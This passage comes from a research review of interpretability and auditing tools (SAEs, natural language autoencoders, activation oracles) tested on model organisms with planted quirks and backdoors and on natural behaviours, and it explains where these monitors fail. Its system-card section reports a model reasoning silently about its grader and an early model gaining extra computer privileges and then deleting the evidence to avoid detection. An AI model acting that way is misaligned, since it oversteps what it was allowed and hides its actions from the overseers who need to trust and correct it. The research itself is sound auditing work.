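Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because the scores barely rose above noise. They used an existing SAE with 16,384 latents for one layer of Gemma. They ranked the latents by how much more active each was in the quirky model than in the original on 50 general-knowledge prompts. The score was the share of the top 150 latents whose descriptions a judge considered relevant to the quirk.

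The researchers estimated the noise by applying the judge for one quirk to models with the other. Only 1 of 12 models scored above the threshold for its quirk, and only just (0.062 against 0.057). The best Italian-food model scored 0.070, below its threshold of 0.075. Each threshold is imprecise because it came from only seven control scores.

On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine models scored above the threshold. So the SAE contained relevant latents, but to find them an auditor would have needed to know which subject to ask about. The test covered only one SAE, with ready-made descriptions, on a small model, so other SAEs might do better.

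### Leaked training data

Narrow training can also leave traces in what a model writes. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from 2026, examined AuditBench models based on Qwen. The models' training documents described PRISM-4 and a fictional laboratory called Nexus. Of 18,584 completions generated without PRISM-4 in the system prompt, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. When asked what had inspired the author of an unspecified book, one model trained to flatter users credited PRISM-4 and its habit of offering "personalized praise".

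Arcadia Alignment checked 300 of these leaks. In 41% of them, the prompt had nothing to do with AI, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as an established fact. Such leaks therefore make up roughly $0.152 \times 0.41 \times 0.5 \approx 3\%$ of all completions. An auditor who read 100 random completions would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one, and could learn the hidden behaviour without any special tool.

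Independent researchers commenting on the note describe a way to find such leaks automatically. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big( -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \Big)$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $t$ given the earlier tokens. The method generates many completions and ranks them by the gap between the perplexity of a trusted reference model and that of the organism. A sentence about PRISM-4 might have a perplexity of 30 under the reference model and 4 under the organism, and so rank near the top. An ordinary sentence might have a perplexity of 12 under both.

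According to these researchers, the top 10 or 100 completions very often reveal the behaviour in many public model organisms, including some with backdoors. An auditor using this tool had an average detection rate of 0.73 on AuditBench, higher than with any tool previously tested on it. The method needs output probabilities but no activations. Its inventors argue that a real deceptive model wouldn't reveal its behaviour this way, so they don't take the result as evidence that the method would work on one, and they warn that a tool's success on AuditBench may be misleading.

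### Damaged models

Arcadia Alignment also found that many model organisms follow instructions less well and have less consistent preferences than the models they were made from, even when they do well on a general-knowledge exam. One AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original.

An AuditBench developer replied that the team had deliberately trained its models without reasoning and had given the Qwen versions a new chat format, which probably explains the problem. The main AuditBench results came from Llama models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, because a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. But the commenter agreed that the planted behaviours were more obvious than they should be for testing auditors, and neither person disputed the leaks.

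Damage to a model can make a planted behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens revealed more about models that had kept more of the original model's abilities, with rank correlations of 0.76 for general knowledge and 0.61 for chat quality. This suggests that a more realistic organism isn't always harder to read. However, the 19 models share only three quirks, so they aren't independent cases.

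Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 80 models that follow a hidden rule when making yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The released versions had learned to give a one-word answer, and their chat quality had dropped to 86% of the original model's. After the models were retrained with DPO, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most.

The pattern was less consistent in 163 models with planted medical biases. Among models biased by a patient's race, the Jacobian lens revealed more in those with more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models biased by gender, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (−0.40). These correlations suggest that a tool may fail on a damaged model because of the damage, but they don't show what caused the differences.

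### What a planted score measures

If some tools rely on traces more than others, a planted test can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose tool A identifies the behaviour in 70% of models with a trace and 10% of models without one, while tool B identifies it in 40% and 30%. A test on narrowly trained organisms would rank A first, even though B identifies the behaviour three times as often in models without a trace.

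*The Model Organism Lottery* can't show how often tools swap ranks like this, because its four scores use different scales. AuditBench provides more direct evidence, since the best tool there depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. A trace also explains some puzzling successes. For example, when NLA descriptions named a Taboo model's secret word before the user had typed anything, they probably reflected a constant shift of the kind that Minder and colleagues found.

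Some natural behaviours may leave traces too. Cloud and Slocum point out that the later stages of training at AI companies are probably much narrower than pretraining, and that a scheming model's intentions might show up in unrelated contexts. Minder and colleagues' results on chat training suggest that ordinary post-training leaves much weaker traces, but they don't rule out strong traces from narrower training, such as long training on a single kind of task.

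### More realistic planting

Researchers can also build better organisms. Wang and colleagues recommend DPO, followed by moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

$$W = (1 - q)\, W_{\text{original}} + q\, W_{\text{trained}}$$

In one model with a bias about patients' ages, lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.8 barely changed the bias's strength. The bias fell below the required level only when $q$ was 0.6 or lower. As the weights moved back towards the original model's, medical accuracy rose from 82% towards 97% of the original's.

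Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data, although Minder and colleagues' results might seem to support doing so. In Wang and colleagues' medical models, the chat data gave the written reasoning a recognisable style, with more bullet lists, for example. There was also no trace for the chat data to remove, because even the models trained without it had almost no readable shift in their activations. Narrow training evidently doesn't always leave a trace that these methods can read. Wang and colleagues also warn that their measures of realism are proxies, and that researchers could optimise the measures without making the models more realistic.

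Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on model organisms made in many different ways, including distilled ones, which take few resources to produce. Their own integrated models are only a partial solution, because the quirk enters at just one stage of training. The researchers expect behaviours that arise earlier to be even harder to detect.

Unrealistic organisms may still be useful for screening out weak tools, if a tool that misses a conspicuous trace is unlikely to find a fainter one. Arcadia Alignment similarly argues for organisms with an extreme version of a behaviour, as a worst case for testing methods meant to remove it. However, an extreme behaviour is usually easy for auditing tools to find, so finding it is weak evidence that a tool will find a subtle one.

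Failure is more informative, but only if the organism still works normally and the tool is run on relevant text. The SAE in Szablewski and colleagues' study would have failed a screening test based on general-knowledge prompts, but it detected the submarine quirk when the prompts were about military subjects.

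## From planted behaviours to natural ones

Researchers don't know in advance what causes a behaviour that arose in ordinary training, so they have to establish the cause before they can test a tool on it. Karvonen and colleagues do this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* by finding an odd response to a real user's prompt, editing the prompt, and measuring whether the response changes. They count a tool as useful if it helps someone predict the results of such edits.

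### Turning odd answers into true and false claims

The target model answers 4,714 prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question for detecting the behaviour in a single response. An agent then runs 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and has another model answer the same question about each response. Finally, a judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation of the behaviour. Each investigation costs about $2.

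In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function that computes

$$\text{randomNum}(\text{max}, \text{min}) = \lfloor r \cdot \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min}$$

where $r$ is a random number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For randomNum(10, 2), the first term runs from 0 to 9, so the result runs from 2 to 11. Gemma traced the steps correctly, but in 26 of 30 responses it then gave a range that ended near "max", such as 2 to 9. The agent tried these edits, among others:

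| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | Change in points | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename both parameters, to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) | −83 | True |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% | −70 | True |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | −43 | Not used |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 | Not used |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | −13 | False |
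| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | +7 | False |

So the names misled Gemma, and the pair did so much more than "min" alone. Every claim has the same form: the edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. If $k$ is the number of responses that show the behaviour, the measured change is

$$\Delta = \frac{\lvert k_{\text{after}} - k_{\text{before}} \rvert}{30}$$

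Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if $\Delta$ is at least 0.5 and false if it is at most 0.15, and they discard claims in between. Each investigation supplies at most two true and two false claims. The false claims are plausible because the agent selected those edits as worth testing.

The gap between the thresholds protects the true labels from chance. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, the difference between two samples of 30 has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so chance alone would almost never produce a change of 50. The false labels are less reliable, because an edit that really changes the rate by 30 points would appear to change it by 15 or less about one time in nine. An agent repeated the edits, and claims whose results did not recur were dropped. Other filters removed vague mechanisms and edits that changed several things at once. After filtering and balancing,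 1,294 of Gemma's 4,433 claims remained.

### No uplift over reading the conversation

A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and one claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. When given a tool, it can also make up to five queries about Gemma's activations. It can ask an activation oracle about a stretch of the conversation, or request NLA descriptions or the 15 most active SAE latents for up to 32 tokens at a time. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with an NLA beat baselines at finding the root cause of misbehaviour in Marks and colleagues' hidden-objective model, and could succeed without the model's training data.

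The table shows the AUROC on Gemma's claims for Opus and two other predictors.

| Predictor sees | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. With this many claims, the margin of error on each difference should be at most about 0.03, so any improvement the test missed would be small.

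Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to overturn the result, but none of their changes produced any uplift over reading the conversation alone. When they varied the number of queries and the number of tokens per query, the difference stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. They also gave the predictor every NLA description at once for short conversations, had Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, restored the claims that the filters had removed, and switched the target to Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. Careless use of the tools is an unlikely explanation, because all four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three of them on NLAs.

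The tools' output reversed the predictor's answer on 8% to 16% of claims, usually to "this edit won't matter". With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Two cases from earlier runs show how this happens. In one, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if told that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA descriptions contained nothing about whether a model can write text or only encode it, and the predictor rightly lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25. In the other case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly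 concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

### Causes in the prompt and causes in the weights

The NLA descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. In a sample of 479 true claims, a judge found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only three. There were weaker hints for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but these mostly repeated information already available to the predictor from the conversation. Adding them to its predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

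Karvonen and colleagues think that planted quirks are easier to find because they show up as concepts that don't belong in the conversation. With a secret-word model, an auditor can look at which concepts are active as the assistant's answer begins and pick one that appears nowhere in the conversation. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that make this possible. The cause of Gemma's coding error, by contrast, was already in the prompt, so a tool that reports "max" and "min" gives the predictor no new information.

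However, the natural test also asks a different kind of question. Auditing games ask what a model is hiding, while this test asks whether one thing caused another. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a causal question about a planted cause. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of conversation look alike, and a reader of the NLA description had to judge whether the hint had caused the answer. The score is

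$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_0}{1 - \text{AUC}_0}$$

where $\text{AUC}_0$ is the reader's result with a description taken from a different conversation. No reader of the NLA descriptions gained more than 8%, and none of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned a hint. Text from an activation oracle or the logit lens gave a gain of at most 5%.

So the tools also worked poorly when researchers had planted the cause. Hints and parameter names are both part of the prompt, whereas a secret word is stored in the weights. Whether the cause is in the prompt or the weights may matter more for these tools than whether somebody planted the behaviour.

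### What the test leaves open

The predictor could read activations but not change them, because steering the model would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the tools would help an investigator who can intervene. It also excludes tools that examine the model's weights or circuits, and the missing link between cause and effect may be visible only there.

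Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could do, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to foresee, but there is probably some room for improvement. After Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, it scored 0.015 higher on the unfiltered claims than Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. A much larger Qwen model trained the same way scored 0.033 higher than Opus 4.8. Qwen3-8B did not seem to benefit from special access to its own workings, because a Llama model trained on the same claims predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well.

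The test is also only a stand-in for the cases where auditors need help, because anyone who can sample from a model can run the edit and doesn't need a tool to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues see failure here as a bad sign for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised that it was being tested. This is reasonable but not certain, because the tools are better at finding concepts that are active but absent from the text, such as a secret word, and a silent suspicion of being tested might be similar.

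### Planted hints as a training target

Hints can also exaggerate the success of methods that don't read activations. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that lets another model, the monitor, predict how they would answer a changed question. For example, if a professor's supposed opinion swayed the answer, the reasoning should mention it. The monitor's score rose by 35 points with planted hints of this kind, but by 2 points with more varied changes, such as asking for the least instead of the most.

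These two figures use different scores. The first is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches (TPR) and the share of uninfluenced answers that it passes (TNR):

$$G = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR}}$$

The second is plain accuracy. On one exam, the hints changed 35% of the answers, so a monitor that never suspected a hint would be 65% accurate but have a $G$ of 0. $G$ therefore has much more room to rise than accuracy does. Hase and Potts also trained separate models for the two settings, so the figures don't show how much of the benefit of training on hints carries over to the other setting.

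Another of their comparisons uses $G$ for both types of hint. $G$ rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The size of the improvement therefore depended on the type of hint, even within the planted setting.

Training on natural behaviour carried over to hints rather better. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B its own verdicts on moral dilemmas where the user had stated an opinion, and asked whether removing the opinion would change the verdict. Before training, the model always answered yes. After training only on claims from the prompt-editing experiments, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. It did worse on exam questions with hints, answering yes in 53% of the cases where the hint had made no difference.

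### One tool, diverging scores

If planted tests were a good guide to natural ones, a tool that improved on the first should also improve on the second. In Bazzani and Mossing's training study, the same NLAs' scores on different tests diverged after the early gains. The table shows the trends averaged over 12 training runs, all on activations from Qwen3-8B:

| Test | What the description should reveal | From round 100 to round 500 |
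|---|---|---|
| Secret words | The word a model has learned to hide | Improved for most of training |
| Injected concepts | A concept whose direction researchers added to the activations | Improved for most of training |
| Historical period | When a passage from a book was written | Declined |
| Mathematical reasoning | A plausible method behind an answer given without written working | Declined |
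| Hint influence | Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Stayed flat |
| Blog author's age | The writer's age group | Stayed flat |

Using the secret-word score to decide when to stop training would have produced an NLA that had earlier been better at history and maths. Six tests are too few to show that planted and natural scores generally diverge, but they do show that one can improve without the other.

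The best way to use a finished NLA also differs between tests. Describing every token of a long conversation takes a lot of compute, so Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average activation over a window of tokens. On secret words, wider windows gave steadily worse results, because the word appears mostly at the token that opens the assistant's turn. They also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete, and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. In those cases, descriptions revealed the invention more often as the window widened, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. Nobody had trained Qwen to invent results, so this test is closer to natural behaviour, and the window that works best for secret words is a poor choice for it. However, the fabrication scores vary a lot between training runs.

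### Why useful information goes missing

Bazzani and Mossing propose three possible causes. One is that the activations don't contain the information. This might explain the flat scores for hints and author age, which also didn't rise with improvements such as letting the NLA read many layers at once. Claude Opus 4.8 is much worse at inferring a blogger's age from the text than a book's period or a writer's native language, so Qwen's activations may not contain much information about age either.

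This explanation looks weaker for hints. In Denamganaï's experiment, a linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. The activations therefore contained this information, but the NLAs' output didn't include it. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples and applied at the token position where it had worked best on Qwen. The experiment also used different models and hints from Bazzani and Mossing's.

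Another possible cause is that the information is present but training doesn't reward the NLA for reporting it, which fits the declining scores for maths and historical period. Repeating nearby text, by contrast, helps a great deal in rebuilding the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained one version to read the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the 12-token NLA.

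Denamganaï also proves that a good reconstruction can't guarantee a truthful description. Let $V$ be the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor, and $\sigma$ a rule that swaps words, for example "rabbit" and "mouse". If the verbaliser applies the swap and the reconstructor reverses it, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The reconstruction is just as good as before, but a human reader would misidentify every rabbit. This example shows that the loss permits a private code, but not that NLAs usually learn one. A reconstructor from a different model family, using the Qwen NLA's descriptions, distinguished true accounts from false ones about as well as the NLA's own reconstructor did, so a private code doesn't explain that NLA's failures.

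The remaining possibility is that training rewards reporting the information, but the NLA hasn't finished learning to do it. That would explain why the scores for secret words and injected concepts were still rising. Longer training would help only in this case. If the loss rewards the wrong things, researchers need a different objective, and if the activations lack the information, no NLA can supply it.

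### Audits without an answer key

Developers already use these tools on models they are preparing to release, and they report some of the findings in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Bazzani and Mossing describe two examples from Anthropic. While Claude Opus 4.8 was still in training, some NLA descriptions suggested that it was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned one. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions presented this removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

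The Mythos model's actions show that it removed the evidence, and the NLA description adds a motive. The motive matters because a model might also delete files to be tidy, but nothing outside the model can confirm it. Tests where the truth is known also show that NLA descriptions are a poor guide for telling similar accounts apart. In another of Denamganaï's tests, a language model read NLA descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and had to pick the true summary of a conversation. Its AUROC was 0.857 when the alternatives were summaries of other conversations. It fell to 0.615 when the alternatives were copies of the true summary with one or two details changed, which is only slightly better than the 0.563 it reached with a description from an unrelated conversation. When it read the conversation itself, it scored 0.999.

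That test used one description per conversation, while Anthropic's researchers read many and look for recurring themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims in NLA descriptions usually fit the general theme of the text, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. These findings make a broad theme such as concealment more credible than any single detail, but the NLA may still have inferred the theme from events in the conversation that a human reader would also notice.

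Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly verify their findings about silent test recognition, because nobody can observe what a model believes, so they used indirect checks. The NLA's descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluation transcripts than on real user traffic, and less often after the researchers had made the evaluations more realistic. Both results would be expected if the model suspected a test, but also if the descriptions only reflected that the text looked artificial, whether or not the model had concluded anything from that.

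According to Karvonen and colleagues, the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 contain similar findings, including unspoken negative emotions, and mostly present them with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

### Guessing the cause without the tool

A common defence of unreliable tools is that they can still suggest hypotheses for other methods to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs this way, and they checked their own cases with other methods. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, they replaced the word "vodka" in the message with "champagne". The model still answered in Russian, so that word alone hadn't caused the switch.

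Karvonen and colleagues asked whether anyone needed an NLA to think of these hypotheses. They took four published cases, described each behaviour to two older models without giving its cause, and asked for their five best guesses at the cause, ten times each. Both models had finished training before the NLA paper appeared, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. The last two columns show how often the published cause was the first guess and how often it was among the first three.

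| Behaviour | Cause found with the NLA | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English message in another language | Training examples with translated prompts but untranslated replies | 9 and 10 of 10 | 3 and 6 of 10 |
| Reports the right result although a calculator tool returned a wrong one | It had worked out the result itself and trusted that | 10 and 10 of 10 | 10 and 10 of 10 |
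| Completes a rhyming couplet | It plans the rhyme word before starting the second line | 2 and 8 of 10 | 7 and 10 of 10 |
| Keeps stating a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicts | It had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 and 10 of 10 | 6 and 10 of 10 |

This weakens the case for NLAs as a source of ideas but doesn't settle it. There were only four cases, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. An investigator with a list of guesses also still has several possibilities to check. Opus 4.5 left the cause of the language switching out of its first three guesses in four of ten attempts, so the NLA may have saved time there. But if NLAs help by picking the right hypothesis from a list, the prompt-editing test measured that skill directly, and the tools gave no uplift.

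Guessing also requires a behaviour to describe, and a model that reasons about a grader without mentioning it may do nothing that looks odd. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools could be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts for such cases. An auditor probably already suspects that this kind of reasoning occurs, but doesn't know which transcripts to read.

The usefulness of scanning depends partly on the number of false alarms. In Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test, the false-alarm rate on transcripts without an invented result was about 1%. At that rate, scanning 100,000 such transcripts would produce about 1,000 false alarms. An investigator could dismiss these by checking whether the reported result came from a tool, but has no comparable record to check when an NLA's output suggests that a model was silently thinking about its grader.
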